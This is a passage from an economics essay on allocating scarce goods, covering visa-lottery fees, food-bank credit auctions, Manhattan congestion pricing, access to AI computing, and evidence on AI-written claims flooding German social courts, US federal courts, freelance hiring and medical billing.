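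Such a fee might end the incentive to inflate wage levels. USCIS runs the weighted draw only if registrations exceed the places available (*FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4*, 2026). If the fee pushes registrations below that point, everyone who can pay gets a place and extra tickets are worthless. The visas would then go to the employers willing to pay the most.

### Food banks that bid with credits

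A price can be charged in something other than money. Feeding America, a charity network, passes food from manufacturers and shops to about 200 local food banks. Until 2005 its headquarters offered each truckload to whichever food bank had received the least relative to the poverty in its area. It didn't know what each food bank already had from local donors, so it might offer potatoes to a food bank in Idaho that already had plenty.

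Its replacement, which the economist Canice Prendergast helped to design, gives each food bank an allowance of artificial money, called shares, based on how many poor people live in its area. Food banks use their shares to bid for truckloads in sealed auctions twice a day, and the highest bidder wins. Each night the system redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again according to need.

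Headquarters decides how much each food bank can claim in total, using figures that the food bank doesn't control. The food bank, which knows its own needs better than headquarters does, decides what to claim. A high bid for pasta leaves it with less to spend on cereal.

In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or about $115 million a year. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. They could do this because cereal and pasta were expensive while fresh produce was often nearly free. A food bank that was short of everything could spend its shares on large amounts of cheap food, while a well-stocked one could save for something rare.

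Before the change, some directors feared that a market would favour the strong. John Arnold, who ran a food bank in Michigan, objected: "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Food banks cannot buy shares with dollars, but rich ones keep some advantages. A food bank with generous local donors can sell its surplus to others for shares, although the others then get the food. The rule is also not strategy-proof, because winners pay what they bid, and a food bank that can guess its rivals' bids can save shares by bidding just above them. Feeding America lets small food banks borrow shares and bid jointly, which reduces the disadvantage of having few staff.

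These results are the best evidence that prices can work without favouring wealth, but they come from unusually good conditions. The bidders are only a couple of hundred charities with a common purpose, and nobody can create a new one quickly. Most importantly, public statistics measure a region's need far better than they measure a single patient's or student's.

### Paying to drive into Manhattan

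New York charges drivers in ordinary money. Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours, and $2.25 at night. Trucks pay more, and passengers in taxis and app-based cars pay a small charge on each trip. Cameras and electronic tags record who enters, and drivers can't get a faster trip by saying it is urgent.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the charge and spends the revenue on public transport, reported after a year that about 11% fewer vehicles were entering the zone than it would have expected without the charge. An independent study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh, Vasserman and colleagues, 2025), used Google Maps data and found that speeds within the zone rose by about 15% in the first months. Traffic also sped up on roads that drivers use to reach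 the zone, so some people saved time without paying anything.

Drivers who pay the charge gain unequally. If it saves a driver 12 minutes over a day, the time alone is worth $9 only to someone who values an hour at $45 or more. A cleaner is more likely to give up the trip than a surgeon who is equally late, which is again honest outbidding.

How much the charge hurts poor people depends on how many of them drove before it began. The Community Service Society, an anti-poverty organisation, estimated before the charge started that only about 2% of working people in poverty who live outside Manhattan drove to jobs there. Most poorer commuters use the trains and buses that the revenue pays for, so Weitzman's warning that the use of the money may matter most applies here. The result would be much less favourable in a city where poor people have to drive.

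The MTA charges drivers half price at peak hours after their first ten trips in a month if their household income is $50,000 or less or they receive certain benefits. Someone who drives in on 20 days a month pays $135 instead of $180. Someone who drives in ten times or fewer, perhaps for hospital appointments, saves nothing. Some disabled people qualify for a separate exemption.

Each concession brings back a claim that the MTA has to check, and applicants for the discount must show proof of income or benefits. Drivers may also avoid the charge by forging or covering their number plates. This kind of cheating conceals the driver's identity rather than misstating their need for the trip. That is an improvement for the operator, which can check plates with cameras but has no way to verify how badly someone needs to be in Manhattan.

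### Access to AI models

AI companies face the same choice when they allocate computing time. Software developers mostly pay for each token, and some pay more to be served first. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged half the standard rate for slower processing and double for priority processing. In February 2026, Anthropic began selling a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran up to two and a half times faster at six times the price. Under per-token pricing, developers gain nothing by claiming to be in a hurry, and they save nothing by splitting their usage across ten accounts.

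Subscriptions are different, because a flat fee makes each extra request free until the user reaches a limit. In April 2025 Anthropic introduced plans at $100 and $200 a month that allowed 5 and 20 times as much use as its $20 plan. The $200 plan therefore gave twice as much use per dollar as the $20 plan to anyone who could use it fully or share it with others.

When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it said that a few subscribers ran its coding tool around the clock and that others were sharing accounts or reselling access. One user on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. A per-account limit prevents excessive use through a single account, but it also makes a second account more valuable.

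The largest reported case involved well-resourced organisations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, few enough for many accounts to resemble ordinary customers. One network of resellers had run more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. The companies also wanted to get around a ban on use from China, so the case is better evidence of how easily a company can obtain false identities than of how much computing time it can win from other users.

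Providers have responded by making extra identities harder to create. OpenAI sets developers' rate limits by how much they have paid and how long they have been customers. Since 2025 it has also required organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some models, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The document limit resembles the visa lottery's passport rule, although a company with many employees could use many of their documents.

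Users need more than money to get access for the most sensitive uses. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who defend computer systems verify their identity, or have their employer apply, to use its models for security work with fewer restrictions. Selecting users this way reduces the role of price but gives applicants a new reason to misdescribe themselves. It also favours established firms, which can prove who they are more easily than an unknown researcher can.

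The closest AI equivalent to the food banks' shares is free computing time for research. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource since 2024. It gives researchers access to computers and models, some of them donated by companies. Researchers don't need money to take part, so a small college can compete with a rich university. But a food bank's budget is based on poverty figures it can't change, while researchers get computing time by writing a proposal that explains why they need it.

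## Field evidence on claims written with AI

People who want free computing time for research, a disability benefit or a court's help have to make their case in writing. The effort used to limit how many people applied and how well they argued, much as burdensome procedures do in the models of allocation without money. A language model can now do most of the work in a minute. This helps honest people who could never manage the paperwork, but also people who exaggerate. Both effects appear in the records as more and longer claims.

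### Surges of claims on public services

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for public services that are under strain because AI has made them easier to access. They first used a language model with web search to list 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries, including benefits, courts, tax and planning. They kept a service only if AI could plausibly have cut the effort of applying, demand had visibly changed, and officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. That left 84 cases in 11 countries.

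Officials pointed to AI in 58 of the cases. In the other 26, only outside sources did, such as news organisations or legal journals. Only 25 cases include volume figures, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues argue that anyone who doubts AI's role would have to explain why so many bodies made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news, and AI is a convenient explanation for an overloaded office, so their judgements may be less independent than they look. The search also kept only positive cases, so it can't show how common such surges are, and Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim.

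In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write text and did the rest by hand. Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some filings to German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most applicants seem to have acted in good faith. The exceptions include AI-generated medical certificates in claims for disability benefit in Brazil, and organised campaigns that challenged voters' registrations in the United States.

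The services most at risk, such as courts and tax refunds, are those where a successful claim is worth money and where AI removes the difficulty of the paperwork that used to keep people away.

An increase in the number or length of claims does not mean that more of them are false. Schmitz and colleagues recount that reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, because reporting had become easier. Many governments set their budgets on the assumption that some eligible people will never apply. A surge in truthful claims could exhaust those budgets, and it would also take up the limited time of the officials who read them.

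### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants pay no court fees and don't need a lawyer, so AI can remove most of the remaining effort of bringing a claim. Schmitz and colleagues cite a report that some of these courts attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI.

Official figures show a rise of that size only in urgent applications, which ask a court for a provisional order within weeks. In Duisburg these rose by 53%, from 705 to 1,080, while ordinary suits rose by 10%, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). In Gelsenkirchen urgent applications rose by 42%, according to Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026). Across North Rhine-Westphalia, which includes both cities, ordinary suits rose by 9%, according to the justice ministry's data series, *Geschäftsentwicklung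 der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (JM NRW, 2026). In neighbouring Hesse, suits and urgent applications together rose by 19%, according to Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026).

The longer series put these increases in proportion:

| New cases | 2017 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia, suits | 77,580 | 72,388 | 60,671 | 66,308 |
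| Hesse, suits and urgent applications | 22,402 | 20,120 | 17,067 | 20,330 |
| Gelsenkirchen, urgent applications | 814 | 431 | 474 | 671 |
| Duisburg, urgent applications over basic income | 1,205 | 667 | 503 | 728 |

All four figures were higher in 2017, before people had chatbots to write for them. The 2025 figures reversed a long decline, and the rise has continued. Hesse's courts received 6,138 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 46% more than a year earlier.

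The evidence for AI's role comes from the filings themselves. In Duisburg the jump came in the second half of 2025, and many of the applicants had no lawyer. Their filings were often extremely long, and judges regularly found citations to court rulings that don't exist. Gelsenkirchen's judges think AI helps write a considerable share of the filings by unrepresented people in basic-income cases, but few in pension cases. The court says these estimates rest on experience, since nobody labels AI text.

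The rise in cases also has causes other than AI. Hesse's court names the weak economy and the rising cost of living first, and blames AI mainly for longer filings. New cases there rose by 42% in basic income for jobseekers and not at all in accident insurance, a pattern that hardship could explain as well as AI. Duisburg's report mentions that a regional authority changed its practice on assistants for children in nurseries, which led mostly to urgent applications. AI probably explains much of the extra length of filings and some of the extra cases, but the figures don't show how much.

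### Who files with AI, and who wins

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers two decades of US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Until 2023, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. That share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, when there were 41,490 such cases, up from an earlier average of 23,210 a year. The rise was concentrated in types of case where people already often represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure, while numbers barely changed in specialised fields like patents.

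An AI detector found machine-written text in 1% of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and probably underrepresents complaints by people without a lawyer.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that household debt was also rising, that people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers, and that AI detectors are unreliable. Rising debt doesn't explain the figures well, because it should have increased the number of defendants without lawyers. That number fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled. The detector also wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. Another of the paper's objections is harder to dismiss. The biggest jump came in 2025, when federal agencies were dropping cases they had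 brought on the public's behalf, and some people may have sued because nobody else would.

In Shah and Levy's data, results did not get worse after ChatGPT, as they should have if easier drafting had mostly attracted bad claims. Among cases without lawyers that ended within 180 days, losses and dismissals together made up about 79% before ChatGPT and 76% after. Settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, while outright wins stayed below 1%. More people therefore got something from going to court, with no sign that the average claim had become weaker.

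Cases without a lawyer also created more work. Filings, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of such a case rose from an average of 16.9 to 23.3. Together with the increase in cases, this raised the total per court by 158%.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, tried to identify the AI users themselves. He scored complaints by people without lawyers on sentence lengths, vocabulary and words that language models favour, and set the threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT. He then compared the complaints above and below it in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases:

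| Complaints since ChatGPT, not on a court form | Likely AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Fee waived because of low income | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The likely AI users were more often newcomers, which counts against the idea that a few habitual litigants are behind the surge. They were not clearly poorer, since the difference in how often they received fee waivers could be due to chance. Among all plaintiffs without lawyers, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% as their numbers grew, which means many of the new plaintiffs could pay the $405 filing fee.

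Complaints that were likely written with AI cited more law, but they won less often and were dismissed more often. The gap in wins means little, because only 47 of these cases ended in a clear judgment, and plaintiffs won about three of them. The gap in dismissals is more reliable, but it doesn't show that AI hurts people's chances. The score used to detect AI flags text that still reads like a chatbot's, so people who used AI well and rewrote the result are counted as non-users. Some of the AI users would never have filed without it. A dismissal also usually means that the claim had a legal defect, not that the plaintiff lied.

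### When good writing stops being a signal

Courts have to read every claim, but an employer can choose which applicants to take seriously. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how much good writing used to help with that choice on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for small jobs with a short proposal and a price. An employer there gets around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

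Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on the proposal. Before language models spread, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better than average raised the applicant's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and applicants who made the effort were more likely to finish the job.

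In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals. Among proposals written with the tool, the better-tailored ones came from people who had spent less time on them. Across the site, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the work.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of this by fitting a model to the earlier data and simulating the same market without proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Without proposals, they had to rely mostly on price, and able workers tended to charge more. Reputation scores and other visible facts about workers explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Wages fell by 5%, while employers ended up slightly better off because cheaper labour more than made up for the worse matches.

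These hiring figures come from a simulated extreme in which proposals carry no information, whereas real proposals may still carry some. But the mechanism matters for any allocator that reads written claims, because when the text no longer separates strong claims from weak ones, an allocator that falls back on price will favor users with more money.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, on the podcast empiricrafting, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can also make skill easier to see, if able people get more out of the tool than others do. By contrast, *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that language models improve weaker applicants' cover letters most, but mainly in standard passages that recruiters hardly weigh, so the letters don't bring more interviews. Recruiters who learn that applicants use AI put more value on good letters written by people.

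### Medical notes and billing

American doctors claim payment for office visits at levels up to 5, with higher pay for longer or more complex visits, and their notes have to justify the level. AI scribes listen to the conversation and write the notes. In a survey that GAO (2026) cites, the share of clinicians who use AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six large health systems that had introduced AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, visits at all six shifted towards better-paid billing levels. According to the Advisory Board, the head of the Peterson Health Technology Institute says insurers and hospitals privately agree that "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity".

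One innocent explanation for this, from Advisory Board (2026), is that doctors who typed their own notes often left things out and billed less than the visit justified, and a complete record lets them bill for work they did. Trilliant Health also considers fuller documentation the likely explanation. A less innocent explanation is that software that suggests extra codes makes a visit look more serious than it was.

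One way to tell the two apart is to check whether treatment changed along with the record, as investigators did with insurers' diagnosis coding. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports an analysis of maternity care in which hospitals recorded one diagnosis more often, although many of the patients received no transfusion or other suitable treatment. This gap contributed to about $22 million of extra spending in 2023 and 2024. That looks more like inflation, although a mild case may need no treatment. Neither analysis shows that AI was the cause, and hospitals were already billing more stays at the highest severity level between 2014 and 2019, before AI scribes.

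The added billing per doctor is small so far. HIT Consultant (2026) reports a study in which clinicians with AI scribes saw 1.7% more patients and each billed about $167 more a month.

Insurers have begun to respond to claims written with AI. According to *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, a post on the trade blog HCC Buddy, the insurer Cigna has since October 2025 paid many level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly support the claim. This penalises doctors who do complex work but write short notes. AI scribes produce long notes, so the policy gives doctors without a scribe a reason to buy one.

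### Does AI narrow the gap between claimants?

Some evidence suggests that AI narrows the gap between well-resourced claimants and others. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that access to an AI proposal tool on Freelancer.com brought applicants more replies from employers, and that people who had written badly before improved the most. In Duisburg, people use free chatbots to get past a language barrier or because they can't find a specialist lawyer. A well-off claimant could always pay someone to solve those problems.

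But rich claimants can use AI too, and making writing easier for everyone can widen the gap. In the earlier pass-mark example, group A's members could add 20 points to their scores and group B's only 10, which won A 45 of every 80 places. If AI lets B's members add 20 points as well, each group goes back to getting half the places. But if AI lets both groups add ten times as many points as before, A's members can add 200 and B's 100. If scores have no upper limit, the pass mark that fills the places then rises to 220, and A takes all of them.

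So the result depends on whether AI helps the weaker group more than the stronger one. Schmitz and colleagues expect that the price of the best agents could limit some surges to wealthier users. Companies that file claims in bulk for a share of the proceeds can spread the cost of good software over thousands of cases. Georgetown Law points to debt collectors, who use AI to sue in bulk and often win because the debtor never responds. In Shah and Levy's data, cases with lawyers also produced 23% more entries than before. None of these studies records which model a claimant used or how many drafts they tried, so nobody has yet measured whether claimants with better models win more.

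### Why the quickest remedies are the least fair

In over half of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, governments responded to the surge, mostly on a small scale. They brought in AI tools in 21 cases, for example to sort public comments, and made applying harder in 14. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. The president of Hesse's higher social court has suggested reconsidering whether proceedings there should be free.

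Governments like fees because they can introduce them quickly, but fees select claims by expected payout rather than by merit. Suppose a court charges €75. A claimant with a 30% chance of recovering €200 expects to gain €60 and doesn't file. Another with a 5% chance of recovering €5,000 expects €250 and files, despite having a much weaker case. Refunding the fee to winners would make filing worthwhile for the first claimant, since the expected cost drops to €52.50, but only if they can spare €75 until the case is decided. The surge in claims in US federal courts happened despite a $405 fee.

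Identity checks do less harm. They let an office limit how often each person applies, as the passport rule did in the visa lottery, but they don't stop someone from filing 4,000 pages. Structured forms help limit length by leaving less room for free text. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the share of complaints that looked AI-written rose by 4.3 percentage points among those filed on court forms and 13.9 points among the rest, though AI help is also harder to spot on a form.

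NRV (2026), an association of German judges, proposes an online system that guides people through applying to the social courts. This would give claimants without lawyers the help they now seek from chatbots, and judges shorter files. Schmitz and colleagues also prefer redesign to fees, but they warn that redesign can take years, and an office that starts only when the surge arrives will probably have to charge fees or turn people away in the meantime.
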